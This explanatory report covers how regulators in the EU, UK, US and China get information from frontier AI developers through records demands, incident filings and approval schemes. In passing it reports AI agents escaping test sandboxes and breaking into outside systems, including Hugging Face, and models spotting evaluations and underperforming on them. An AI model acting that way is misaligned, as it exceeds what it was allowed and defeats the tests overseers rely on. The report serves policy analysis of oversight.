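# Information asymmetry in the oversight of frontier AI developers: records, training approvals and independent checks

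## What regulators need to know and what developers hold

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, are companies that train AI models at or near the highest current level of capability, though each law sets its own threshold for who counts. Governments have begun to supervise these companies, and a supervising official must eventually judge whether a particular model, or the training of a new one, is safe enough to go ahead. The company that wants to proceed holds nearly all the evidence, because it planned the training, chose the data, ran the tests and keeps the logs. The official reads a submission, which is the set of documents the company hands over in answer to a demand or in support of an application.

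Information asymmetry arises in AI oversight when developers know relevant facts that regulators do not. The fullest current statement of the problem is in the second *International AI Safety Report*, an assessment with an advisory panel drawn from more than 30 countries and international organisations. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) observe there that developers know what data they trained on, what safety problems came up during development and how their models did in internal tests, and that much of this stays undisclosed. Before the present laws existed, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) called for registration and reporting duties in *Frontier AI Regulation*, arguing that regulators who cannot see into AI development may aim at the wrong targets or write rules that backfire. Some of the 24 authors worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, so the case for letting governments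 see more came partly from inside the industry.

### From the training plan to the incident log

A training run is the computation that produces a model. Software passes a huge amount of text and other data through the model and gradually adjusts its billions or trillions of numerical parameters so that it gets better at a set task, usually predicting the next word. Further rounds of training then turn the result into a usable product. A leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop. Bengio and colleagues expect the largest runs to cost more than $1 billion by 2027 if costs keep growing about 3.5 times a year, as they have since 2020. An outside scientist who doubts a developer's account of a run therefore cannot repeat the run to check it.

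The developer accumulates evidence at every stage, and very little of it shows from outside.

| Stage | What the developer holds | What outsiders can see without its help |
|---|---|---|
| Training plan and computing power | Planned size of the run, hardware, budget, expected capabilities | Rough estimates of cost and scale |
| Data | Sources, filtering, human feedback | Almost nothing |
| Evaluation runs | Every test, with its settings and transcripts, including tests that went badly | Nothing before release; afterwards, whatever they find by testing the model themselves |
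| Safeguards | Design, known weaknesses, results of attempts to break them | Weaknesses that users and researchers find after release |
| Internal deployment | Which models the staff use, for what, and with which permissions | As a rule, nothing |
| Incident logs | Records of misuse, malfunctions and near misses | Events that reach a third party or the press |

Developers hold the models and the means to analyse them, as well as records. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (2026), which concerns people who seek evidence from AI companies in legal disputes, lists seven sources of asymmetry, including data, documentation, usage logs, the model itself, the computing power to analyse it and the in-house tools that make analysis practical. A regulator that received a complete copy of a model would still need the computing power and software to examine it.

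Decisions about release depend heavily on capability evaluations, which test what a model can do at a given task. The task may be harmless, such as fixing a fault in a program, or dangerous, such as helping with a cyberattack. The score depends on the procedure as well as on the model. Models do better when they can use a search engine or a calculator, and early language models solved more problems when users asked them to reason step by step. Someone who sees a low score but does not know the procedure cannot tell whether the model lacks the ability or the test failed to reveal it.

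A developer may use its evaluation results in a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. For example, a developer might argue, citing test results, that its model cannot give a novice much help in making a pathogen and that its filters would catch the attempt anyway. Safety cases are useful to officials because they make the developer's reasoning easier to challenge, but the developer still chooses the claims and supplies the evidence. Bengio and colleagues note that there is no established mechanism for validating a developer's pre-release decision that the remaining risk is acceptable.

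The emptiest cell in the table is for internal deployment, which is a developer's use of a model inside the company, whether or not it ever releases the model. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) explains why this stage is hard to observe. When a model is released, customers complain about it, researchers probe it, journalists write about it and competitors compare it with other models, and no company controls the information this produces. A model that only employees use produces no such information, and it may well be the riskier of the two, because companies often run "helpful-only" versions in-house, which comply with any request, and may let them change code or launch training runs. Internal deployment also has no launch day to watch for, since employees can gradually come to rely on an experimental model while engineers keep retraining it.

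### Four gaps

A regulator can lack the facts it needs for four reasons. The developer may withhold what it knows, disclose something that nobody can check, disclose something that the regulator lacks the expertise to interpret, or not know the facts itself.

Withholding looks like the easiest of these problems to fix, since the law can compel an answer, but a regulator has to ask first. Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024) point out in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* that agencies struggle to know what to ask for when they lack insight into what companies are building. Kwon and Casper describe a circular problem with internal models, in which an authority may first need to show that a system falls under its jurisdiction but cannot yet demand the facts that would show it (computing power, capabilities and uses). A register of companies only partly helps, because it identifies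 developers but not their unreleased models.

To verify a developer's claim, a regulator must test it against evidence the developer does not control. A summary of the developer's own risk assessment does not provide that evidence. Guha and colleagues compare AI disclosures with the nutrition label on American food. Random checks of labels had dwindled, and the US Government Accountability Office concluded in 1994 that the accuracy of some 500,000 of them would depend largely on the food industry. Guha and colleagues also warn that an incomplete disclosure can be worse than none, because it reassures people. When US agencies had to publish inventories of their AI systems, Customs and Border Protection at first left out its heavily used facial recognition system. Academics noticed because travellers walked past the cameras every day, but nobody outside a company would notice the same omission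 for a model used only inside it.

Regulators are short of expertise as well as information. A regulator can draft a disclosure rule without understanding much about AI, by demanding everything "relevant" or "material", but interpreting the documents that developers submit is harder. Even deciding what belongs on a list takes judgement. About thirty Stanford students needed over a year to catalogue AI use across the US federal government, where officials disagreed about what counted as AI. Some documents also mislead readers who understand them. Meta trained a model called Galactica on carefully selected scientific papers, and it still produced false science much as models trained on raw web text did. An official with a complete and honest description of its training data might easily have predicted that it would not. Anderljung and colleagues also warn of a political danger, regulatory capture,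 in which an agency that depends on the industry's knowledge comes to serve the industry's interests.

Guha and colleagues concluded from the Galactica case that regulators should ask for test results rather than descriptions of how a developer built its system. This is sound advice, but tests have since become harder to trust, even for developers. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, and that in experiments some have performed below their ability when under evaluation. Tests can miss harm even without such behaviour. In one study they cite, language models tuned to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice or endorsing conspiracy theories, while their benchmark scores stayed about the same. A company could therefore share all of those scores in good faith without revealing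 the problem to the regulator.

Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's vice-president for technology, told journalists in November 2026 that her officials receive incident reports but lack the overall picture. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) attributes this partly to companies sometimes not knowing what their own agents (AI systems that act on their own through software tools) are doing. It also reports that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press. The Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic for details and, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*, is assessing their replies.

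Penalties for concealment can't produce information that nobody has. Requiring disclosure can even do harm. A developer that must "outline potential impacts or risks", in the words of one US government guideline, will write something whether or not it can foresee them, and readers may mistake a guess for a finding. Officials also have difficulty telling why information is missing, because a missing test result may mean that the test went badly, that nobody ran it, or that no good test exists.

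### Why developers keep secrets

Developers have legitimate reasons for not publishing most of this. Their training methods, data and evaluation techniques come from expensive research, and a competitor that read about them could use the results without paying for the research. This concern has some basis. Guha and colleagues cite research which found that companies used the US Freedom of Information Act, a law meant to open government to citizens, largely to learn about one another.

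Security is a stronger reason, and regulators share it. Anyone who copies a model's parameters gets the product of the whole training run, and details of how a company guards them would help a thief. Explaining how safeguards work can also help people get round them, which is why online platforms have long resisted publishing their moderation systems. Privacy is another reason, because training data can contain personal information and usage logs record what people typed.

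Most of these arguments are against publication. They are much weaker against confidential disclosure to an authority with secure premises and vetted staff, and Kwon and Casper point to other high-risk industries where regulators check sensitive material under such protections. Part of the objection still holds, because a regulator's archive is itself a target for theft. Anderljung and colleagues therefore recommend that agencies collect only what they clearly need, set rules for how long to keep it and let few people see it. But the less an agency collects, the more it relies on the developer's choice of what matters.

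Companies decline to describe their training data to protect intellectual property and keep their models secure, but Bengio and colleagues note that this secrecy can also hide the use of copyrighted or unlicensed material. Outsiders cannot tell from the refusal alone whether a company is hiding such use.

### Asking for records and giving permission

Regulators can act on this evidence in two ways. A records demand is a legally backed request that a developer hand over documents or answer questions. It does not by itself stop training or sales, which continue while officials review the material. Prior approval means that an activity may not begin until an authority permits it. Anderljung and colleagues discussed licences for releasing a frontier model widely and for developing one. They considered licensing development because thieves could steal a model, or staff could use it, before any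 release. They thought licences were justified only for the highest-risk activities, and feared that requiring them for the systems of 2023 would burden developers out of proportion to the risk.

After a records demand, the regulator must find a reason to intervene, so whatever it fails to learn works in the developer's favour. Under prior approval, by contrast, the developer must make the case for approval, and gaps in its evidence can count against it. The developer therefore has a strong motive to produce evidence, but an equally strong motive to select the evidence that favours it.

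An official who trusts a submission too much may leave a dangerous system running, or let one onto the market with government approval. Too much suspicion deprives the public of a useful product, delays the developer and costs it money. It can also slow safety research and favour large companies that can afford the paperwork. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) analyses mathematically when a rule can exclude every non-compliant provider without also excluding compliant ones. Some attractive rules fail to do this. Suppose a rule requires at least 75 per cent accuracy for each of two groups of users. One model scores 60 and 100 per cent, another 100 and 60, so both break the rule. A provider that sends each query to one of the two at random averages 80 per cent for both groups and passes. In the paper's terms, the set of non-compliant behaviours is not convex, meaning that a mixture of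 them can pass. The regulator can either ban all such mixtures, which also excludes some honest providers, or choose a different measure.

The errors also differ in how reversible they are. An authority can reverse a refusal a month later. But a model's release can be permanent. Meta gave researchers access to the parameters of its LLaMA model in February 2023, and within a week users had posted them on several websites, where no order could retrieve them. This is a reason for caution whenever outsiders will get the model itself. It is a weaker reason when customers can reach the model only through the developer's servers, because the developer can switch it off.

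Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which a government that acts early may entrench useless rules, while one that waits for better evidence may leave the public exposed. The evidence can also change quickly, as it did for biological weapons. In 2024 Guha and colleagues doubted that language models added much to the danger, because they found that Wikipedia gave pointers substantially similar to those in a much-publicised study of chatbots. In 2025 several companies released new models with additional safeguards because pre-deployment tests could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help. An official relying on the 2024 assessment would have needed those test results to know that it was out of date.

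## How regulators demand records and what they get back

The European Union's AI Act lets officials compel frontier developers to hand over documents, and they first used this power in August 2026. The officials work in the AI Office, a department of the European Commission, the EU's executive. They supervise "general-purpose" models, which can do many kinds of task. Developers of the most powerful ones have extra duties because of the risk of large-scale harm, which the Act calls systemic risk. Soares explains in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (2026) that these duties began in 2025, but the Commission could not investigate a breach or impose a fine until 2 August 2026.

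By then, agents running on OpenAI models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic's Claude models had got into the systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests. Commission officials said at the end of July that both companies had told them about the incidents before going public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The companies also supplied documents voluntarily. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, relays a report that the AI Office found these documents insufficient and turned to formal requests, though her outlet had not verified the report.

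### What the Commission can demand

Under Article 91 of the Act, the Commission can demand the documents and information it needs to check whether a developer complies with Articles 53 and 55. Article 53 deals mainly with technical documentation and copyright. Article 55 requires developers of the most powerful models to evaluate and reduce risks, document their safety tests and report serious incidents. According to a legal briefing on Mondaq, each request must state its legal basis and purpose, the information wanted and a deadline, and must warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading replies. If a reply is inadequate, officials can evaluate the model themselves under Article 92.

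Officials can send a request before they open a formal case. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets out the procedure, also lets them reopen a case that they closed on the basis of incomplete or misleading information. They can use this power against a developer that left something out only if someone finds the omission.

The reference to Articles 53 and 55 also limits the power, because a developer can object that a question relates to neither. This objection is strongest where it is unclear whether the Act applies, as with models being tested.

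### Choosing whom to ask

*AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported on 26 August that the Commission had written to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją. "Istnieje ryzyko* reports that Virkkunen later described two groups: about ten companies with the most advanced models, which were asked about safety, and about twenty that were asked about copyright and training data. The briefing on Mondaq instead puts more than 30 companies in the copyright group alone.

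The copyright group was easy to pick. These companies had stayed out of the AI Office's informal compliance talks and had not published the summary of training content that the Act requires, which anyone could check. Choosing companies for the safety questions was harder because it meant judging whose models were the most advanced, and outsiders can judge that only for models they know about.

Officials can also act on tips. A business that builds products on a developer's model has a legal right to complain to the AI Office. The Commission's Scientific Panel, a group of independent experts, can send an alert if a simple majority votes for it. The alert must give reasons and the relevant facts (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*). Both routes depend on evidence already available outside the company, so they rarely help with internal models.

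The Commission at first declined to name any recipient. cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* identified two in October, and Virkkunen confirmed that Chinese companies were also among the recipients. Such secrecy protects companies that may have done nothing wrong, but a former employee or outside researcher with relevant evidence might not know that anyone is looking for it.

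### From general questions to specific ones

The August safety questions covered security, testing by outside experts, and monitoring of models already on the market. Under security, the Commission asked whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. All three topics concern a company's arrangements, so a developer could answer accurately by describing its sandbox (an isolated environment for testing), its contracts with outside testers and its monitoring software, even if the sandbox had failed several times.

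The Commission enclosed guidance on how outside evaluation should work. Virkkunen explained that advanced models have become harder to assess and that assessing them well takes expertise and time. The guidance makes it harder for companies to call a superficial test an evaluation, but it also lets them see what a good answer looks like before they write one.

On 6 November, more than three months after OpenAI and Anthropic first briefed Virkkunen's officials, the Commission sent the companies a second set of questions, this time about events. DN's *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic sobre ataques* reports that the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, what kinds had occurred in Europe, which models had caused them, and how the companies had changed their practices afterwards. Virkkunen already had incident reports from both companies, but each report describes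 one event. The reports don't give a total, and they don't cover events that a company decided not to report.

The questions also went to a narrow set of recipients. Virkkunen said in the same briefing that other companies had had incidents. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that Google had disclosed one in September, when a Gemini model got into the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test. The model had found information online and guessed credentials that it treated as permitted in the test. Virkkunen did not mention sending Google similar questions.

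Regulators could ask questions that are much harder to answer vaguely. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes a list of questions about models that developers use in their own work. These include how long the models usually run without human steering (seconds, minutes, hours or days), what proportion of changes to the training process a human expert reviews, and whether the company has tried to make a model fool its own monitors. A later inspection could prove an answer to any of these false, whereas a statement that the company has "robust oversight" would be much harder to disprove.

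### The search and the reply

The developer carries out the search. Someone in the company decides which teams, systems and dates a question covers, staff collect the material, and lawyers review it and draft the reply. The regulator doesn't see what the company considered and left out. It can send another request, but it needs some sign that material is missing to know what to ask for.

A company can reply with existing records, such as test logs and staff messages, or with an account it writes for the regulator. Officials will usually find the account easier to read, but the records are better evidence because the people who made them were not thinking about an investigation. If the regulator asks for "a description of your incident response", the company can write an account. A request for every alert from a named monitoring system between two dates gives the company less choice about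 what to include.

Evidence from a third party would help officials check a reply, but whoever supplies it risks having it disclosed to the developer's advisers. Although the Commission must protect business secrets, if it issues preliminary findings against a developer, it can show the file to a small number of the developer's outside lawyers and technical experts. Under the implementing regulation, anyone who volunteers documents accepts this possibility. A company that had suffered an attack might therefore hesitate to send details of its security weaknesses.

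Virkkunen said that every company replied to the August questions. The only published date for replies to the later questions comes from KultureGeek, a small French technology site. Its article *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* reports that the Commission had sent two requests to each of the two companies and received their answers on 24 November. Bloomberg reported on 4 December, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. The Commission's spokesperson did not confirm the plan, but if the sources are right, the answers did not resolve the Commission's concerns.

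The public has little information about what companies have handed over. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, maintained that the Act had already made companies provide information but declined to give details, according to The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*. Whether the replies are excellent or long and empty, staff have to read them. The AI Office employs around 125 people, which Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, considers far too few. When it had 140 staff, only 40 worked on AI safety, according to Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*.

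### Reports that developers must file without being asked

Regulators also receive documents on a schedule. In the EU, the most detailed is the Model Report, which is part of the Code of Practice that companies can voluntarily follow to show that they comply with the Act. When a company that has signed the code's safety chapter puts a model on the market, it must report the model's capabilities and evaluation results. It must also describe how it has used the model and expects to use it, including to develop and test other models. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI had signed by July 2026, but Meta had not. For a company outside the code, a request under Article 91 is a more important way to get the same information.

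For a model that never reaches the market, the AI Office mainly receives the company's Safety and Security Framework. Kwon and Casper point out that the code defines this document as a "high-level description" of processes. Officials may therefore know a company's policy on internal models without knowing what any particular model can do.

Two American states have their own filing rules. California's SB 53 became law in September 2025 and New York's RAISE Act in December 2025. Many of their provisions are nearly identical. Developers themselves write everything they file under either law, as they do in Europe.

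| | EU, for companies that signed the code | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| When a model goes on the market | Detailed Model Report | Public transparency report | Public transparency report |
| Internal use | General description of risk processes | Confidential quarterly summary of risk assessments | Confidential quarterly summary of risk assessments |
| Incidents | Serious incidents at any stage of a model's life | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | Within 72 hours, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
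| Underlying records | The Commission can demand them | Not part of the filing | Not part of the filing |

The last row shows the most important difference. Both state laws require "summaries", which need not include test data, methods or raw incident logs, and Kwon and Casper find no mechanism in either law for checking a summary against what happened. Officials can pass the filings to other agencies, but those agencies receive the same summaries. State attorneys general have general powers to demand documents when they investigate a suspected breach, but they first need grounds for suspicion, which a summary written by the company is unlikely to provide.

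The developer also controls when some of its duties apply. Under both laws, it must review its risk assessments before it uses a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither law defines the word. The company also sets its own criteria for when a model has changed enough to need a new disclosure. Kwon and Casper give the example of a system that a company assesses in January, then retrains and connects to new tools every day in February. By March the system may have quite different abilities, although the company could fairly describe each change as minor. The European code has a similar weakness. A developer must update its Model Report when it has "reasonable grounds to believe" that changes have materially undermined its earlier safety justification, but it judges this for itself.

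The difference between 72 hours and 15 days matters most to the victims of an incident. The owner of a website that an AI agent has broken into can fix the weakness, save the site's logs and warn people whose data the agent may have read, but only after learning of the break-in. Two weeks later, the agent may have returned and routine deletion may have removed the logs. Governments can be victims too. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* lists European, Australian and American sites among the targets of the summer's incidents. A state's filing deadline does not guarantee that a foreign government will be told, and California's starts only when the company discovers the incident. If the company discovers a break-in two months after it happens, a report 15 days after that is on time.

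### Needing the facts to get the facts

An authority normally establishes that the law covers a company's activity, demands information about it, decides whether the company has complied, and then enforces the law. In the circular problem that Kwon and Casper describe, the authority cannot complete the first step for an internal model, because it cannot yet compel the company to disclose the facts that would show that the law applies.

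Their clearest example is a bill in the US Congress, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. Under the bill, the Department of Energy could obtain a developer's code, training data and model parameters on request, a far stronger power than either state has. However, officials would have to know which company to ask. The bill bans companies that do not comply from deploying their models, but the ban covers only models that leave the developer's custody. A company could use a powerful model internally for years, in breach of its duty to take part, and nobody would find out unless an employee spoke up or the company released the model.

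New York uses registration to help officials identify the companies its law covers. A large developer must file a statement before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in the state, and must renew it every two years. California has no register, so its officials must work out which companies are covered.

The EU now faces the same problem. The Act excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and both OpenAI's and Anthropic's incidents happened during tests. Four members of the European Parliament, including Benifei, have warned that the current rules don't cover this phase. A Commission official accepted that the rules do not apply during testing, but argued that they do once a model gets out of the test environment and affects the EU market, as he said happened with Hugging Face. Regnier made the broader claim that the Commission can enforce the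 law "starting from the testing phase" if a loss of control affects the internal market. Bloomberg's sources mention another argument, that the incidents could amount to a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

According to the official, the Commission's authority over an escaped agent depends on whether the agent affected the EU. The Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about this, among other things, in November. A company that disputes the Commission's authority has a reason to answer as narrowly as it honestly can, because its answer may settle the dispute against it. The attack on Hugging Face is public, so the Commission has other evidence of it. But if an agent got into a European company's systems and nobody there noticed, the developer's answer may be the only evidence that it happened.

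Kwon and Casper see a stronger case for applying the Act to models that employees already use in their work. The Act covers a system that a company puts into service "for its own use", and one of its recitals treats a model inside such a system as if it were on the market. On this reading, the Act would cover most working internal models, even if none of them escaped. No regulator has tested this reading yet, and a company could argue that a particular model was under development and not in use.

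### Inquiries in Britain and the United States

British officials have approached the same incidents through data protection law. The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) announced in October 2026 that it had made enquiries with OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests AI models. The ICO wanted to know what risk assessments and safeguards had been in place at the time. Data protection law covers the handling of personal information whether or not a product is on sale, so the ICO can avoid much of the European argument about testing. But it has no general power to investigate an AI model that is dangerous for reasons unrelated to personal data.

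The ICO also contacted the developers' testing partners, who may hold some of the best evidence in cases like Anthropic's. According to KultureGeek, a configuration error at Irregular, an outside testing company, gave Claude real internet access during the tests. A regulator that questions only the developer gets the partner's evidence about such an error second-hand.

The ICO announced the enquiries while they were still open and gave no findings. It also reported that ten AI developers had changed their data protection practices or promised to, but this was the result of a separate two-year supervision programme. The programme no longer included an eleventh company, X.AI, because the ICO had paused discussions with it after opening a formal investigation into its Grok system. Companies often share information more freely when cooperating with a regulator than when under investigation, so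 a regulator that opens a formal investigation may lose access to some of it.

Virkkunen told journalists in Lisbon that several US states are investigating AI companies, according to ECO. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Democrats, who won majorities in both houses of Congress in November, want to examine how AI companies disclose safety incidents. Congressional committees can issue subpoenas, which are legally binding demands for documents or testimony. Representative Lori Trahan is also rewriting a federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, to expand incident reporting and to require disclosure and audits where AI systems help to build new models. These were still plans at the start of December.

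### Privilege, borders and events nobody recorded

A company can refuse to hand over some documents even when a regulator asks for them specifically. In most legal systems, confidential legal advice is privileged, so the client need not disclose it. After a serious incident, a company may ask outside lawyers to run its internal investigation, partly to keep the findings confidential. Officials can still demand the original logs and messages, but they may not get the analysis of what went wrong and who knew about it. They would then have to reconstruct it from thousands of pages, with a much smaller staff than the company's.

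Records are also harder to obtain from developers abroad. The Commission can fine a foreign developer or restrict its model in the EU, which is a serious threat to a company with many European customers but less so to one that earns little there. A developer's own government can also obstruct regulators. European officials waited months to test Anthropic's Mythos model because of US export control orders, and one of them admitted that this could happen again. That dispute concerned access to a model, but a government could use similar orders to hold back technical documents. Location also limits New York's law, which covers only models that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in the state.

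The hardest failure to correct is a developer's ignorance of its own agents, a problem that Virkkunen saw at other companies besides OpenAI and Anthropic. Such a company can honestly report only the incidents it has found. A careful developer that searches all its logs and reports a dozen incidents may therefore look less safe than a careless one that reports two. A regulator can partly guard against this by asking which systems keep logs, how far back the logs go, who or what reviewed them, and what share of agent activity nobody has examined. With those answers, officials could at least tell whether a low count followed a thorough search or hardly any search.

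## How approval before training or release works

As of December 2026, neither US federal law nor the EU's AI Act requires developers to get permission before training or releasing a frontier model. Two bills in Congress would change this in the United States, where an executive order already provides for voluntary reviews. China has reviewed chatbots before release since 2023, and OpenAI has proposed that developers write a safety case before certain kinds of training.

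Prior approval gives officials more leverage than the power to demand records, but they still start from documents the developer wrote. Approval is a much more effective check if officials can examine the model themselves, but it is much weaker if the developer may proceed when they haven't decided in time.

### From trigger to later review

An approval system needs a trigger, a rule that determines which activities need permission. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, uses computing power as its trigger. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, reports that the bill covers systems trained on 10^25 or more operations (individual calculations). A company can work out this number before training starts. For example, 10,000 chips that can each perform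 10^15 operations a second, running at 40 per cent of capacity, together perform 4 × 10^18 operations a second and reach 10^25 in about 29 days. An official who knew the number of chips and the length of the run could do the same calculation.

The number of operations is only a rough guide to danger because better training methods produce the same abilities with less computing, so a threshold fixed in law can go out of date. An earlier bill, the U.S. Congress' *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024), would have had the Secretary of Commerce recommend any changes to its definition at least every two years.

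A trigger can also depend on what a model can do. In Executive Order 14409, signed on 2 June 2026, President Trump asked agencies to develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities. According to the official text, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* in the Federal Register (2026), the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, decides which models count as "covered frontier models". This trigger measures the danger more directly than a count of operations, but it needs a model to test, so officials can use it to choose which finished models to review but not which planned training runs.

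When an activity needs permission, the developer applies and supplies its evidence. Officials check that the application is complete, examine it, ask questions and, if the law lets them, run their own tests. They then approve it, refuse it or approve it with conditions, such as a limit on the size of a training run, a pause for tests halfway through, or restrictions on who may use the finished model.

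The authority must also decide how long its approval lasts, since developers keep changing their models. The American AI Security Act, the second of the two bills, would require another review after "substantial modifications". This has the same difficulty as the state laws on risk summaries, because the developer is the first to judge whether a month of small changes adds up to a substantial modification.

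### Two bills, an executive order and China's reviews

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493 in the Senate, H.R. 10538 in the House) is by far the stricter bill. Work on systems above the threshold would stop immediately. According to Stan, it could resume only when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules, and any company that builds or sells advanced AI would then need a charter from the department. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that companies would also have to submit plans before development and get final approval before public deployment. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) mentions the approval before deployment but not the plans or the charter, so its readers could easily think the bill only requires a licence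 for release.

The bill also permanently bans superintelligence, which its sponsors, Sanders and Casar, have defined in two ways. Their one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, includes systems that "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range" of tasks, as well as systems that someone could easily modify to do so. The press release from the day of introduction, which the Orlando Advocate reprinted as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, instead covers systems that exceed human performance across most domains. Stan's account of the bill text agrees with the press release. Both versions also include any system able to disempower humanity. A model that equals human experts in many fields but surpasses them in few would be banned under the summary's definition but might not be under the press release's.

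Under this bill the developer bears a heavy burden of proof. Casar told reporters that the ban extends to systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans and to modify their own functions. Even many failed attempts to demonstrate such an ability cannot prove that a model lacks it, so the department would have to decide how much testing is enough. It would not have to rely only on the developer's tests, because the sponsors want it to monitor frontier systems at every stage of their life and to supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities.

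People who broke the rules could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, another bill before the U.S. Congress, instead sets fines of at least $1 million a day for deploying an advanced system without complying. At the minimum rate, a month of violations would cost about $30 million, and a company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on a model could decide to pay that.

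Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced the milder American AI Security Act on 10 November 2026. Gottheimer had announced the bill on 18 September, so some reports give an earlier date. According to MeriTalk, a publication on government technology, developers would have to give the NSA access to covered models before their first release, along with information about training, safety tests and deployment plans. The NSA would look for abilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons. It would have 30 days, which could be extended once by another 30, and the developer would generally have to follow its recommendations before deploying the model.

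The bill would correct part of the information asymmetry, because NSA staff could test the model themselves instead of reading the developer's account of its tests. New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public* describes this as "full access". Gottheimer argues that outside testing organisations lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews. He has a point about clearances, because testers who cannot see classified information about weapons may not recognise which of a model's answers would help someone build one. But the NSA would not see the model until after training, when the developer might already have used it internally for months.

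The executive order places even fewer demands on developers. They may ask the government whether a model they are developing counts as a covered frontier model. If it does, they may give the government access for "up to 30 days" before they release it to other trusted partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure, whom the government helps to choose. The order sets no minimum period. Some summaries count the 30 days back from public release, but the order counts them back from the release to partners. It does not provide for a decision when the period ends, so a developer could release the model the day after receiving alarming results.

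Some officials had earlier compared the plan to an "FDA for AI", after the US medicines regulator, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. But Section 3(c) of the order states that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new models. Rep. Josh Gottheimer complained on the day of signing that a purely voluntary order "lacks real teeth", according to his office's *Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Executive Order* (2026). The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies three ways the reviews could miss a dangerous model: a major developer might decline to take part, the criteria might be too narrow, or the review might be too short.

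Developers may still feel some pressure to cooperate. The Congressional Research Service notes that the administration had separately required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities, so a company that refuses a voluntary review knows officials have other powers. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) describes the framework as voluntary in form but points to the institutions it creates, including the NSA's classified tests. Lobbying firm BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) records fears that the system will later become mandatory.

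| | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | American AI Security Act | Executive Order 14409 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | Bill | Bill | In force, but voluntary for developers |
| What needs review | Development and public deployment of advanced systems | First release, and deployment after substantial changes | Nothing; developers choose what to submit |
| What the developer supplies | Plans before development, then a case for deployment | Access to the model, and information on training, tests and deployment plans | Access to the model for up to 30 days |
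| What officials can examine themselves | Frontier systems at every stage | The finished model | The model, while the developer gives access |
| Burden of proof | On the developer | Largely on the NSA, which must find problems before its deadline | On nobody, since no decision follows |
| If officials do not finish | The developer waits | The developer may deploy | The developer may release |

Neither bill seems likely to pass soon. The American AI Security Act is with two House committees, and the Los Angeles Times described the Sanders and Casar bill as very unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress. If the current Congress doesn't pass them before it ends on 3 January 2027, both bills will lapse and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

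Since August 2023, China has required companies to complete a security assessment and register their algorithms before they offer the public a generative AI service that could influence opinion or mobilise people. Under a 2024 technical standard, a company compiles at least 2,000 test questions and tests its model on a random sample of at least 1,000. At least 90 per cent of the sampled questions must get acceptable answers. The Financial Times reported in July 2024 that officials at the Cyberspace Administration of China also tested companies' models themselves, using large batches of questions, many on politically sensitive subjects, and reviewed training data.

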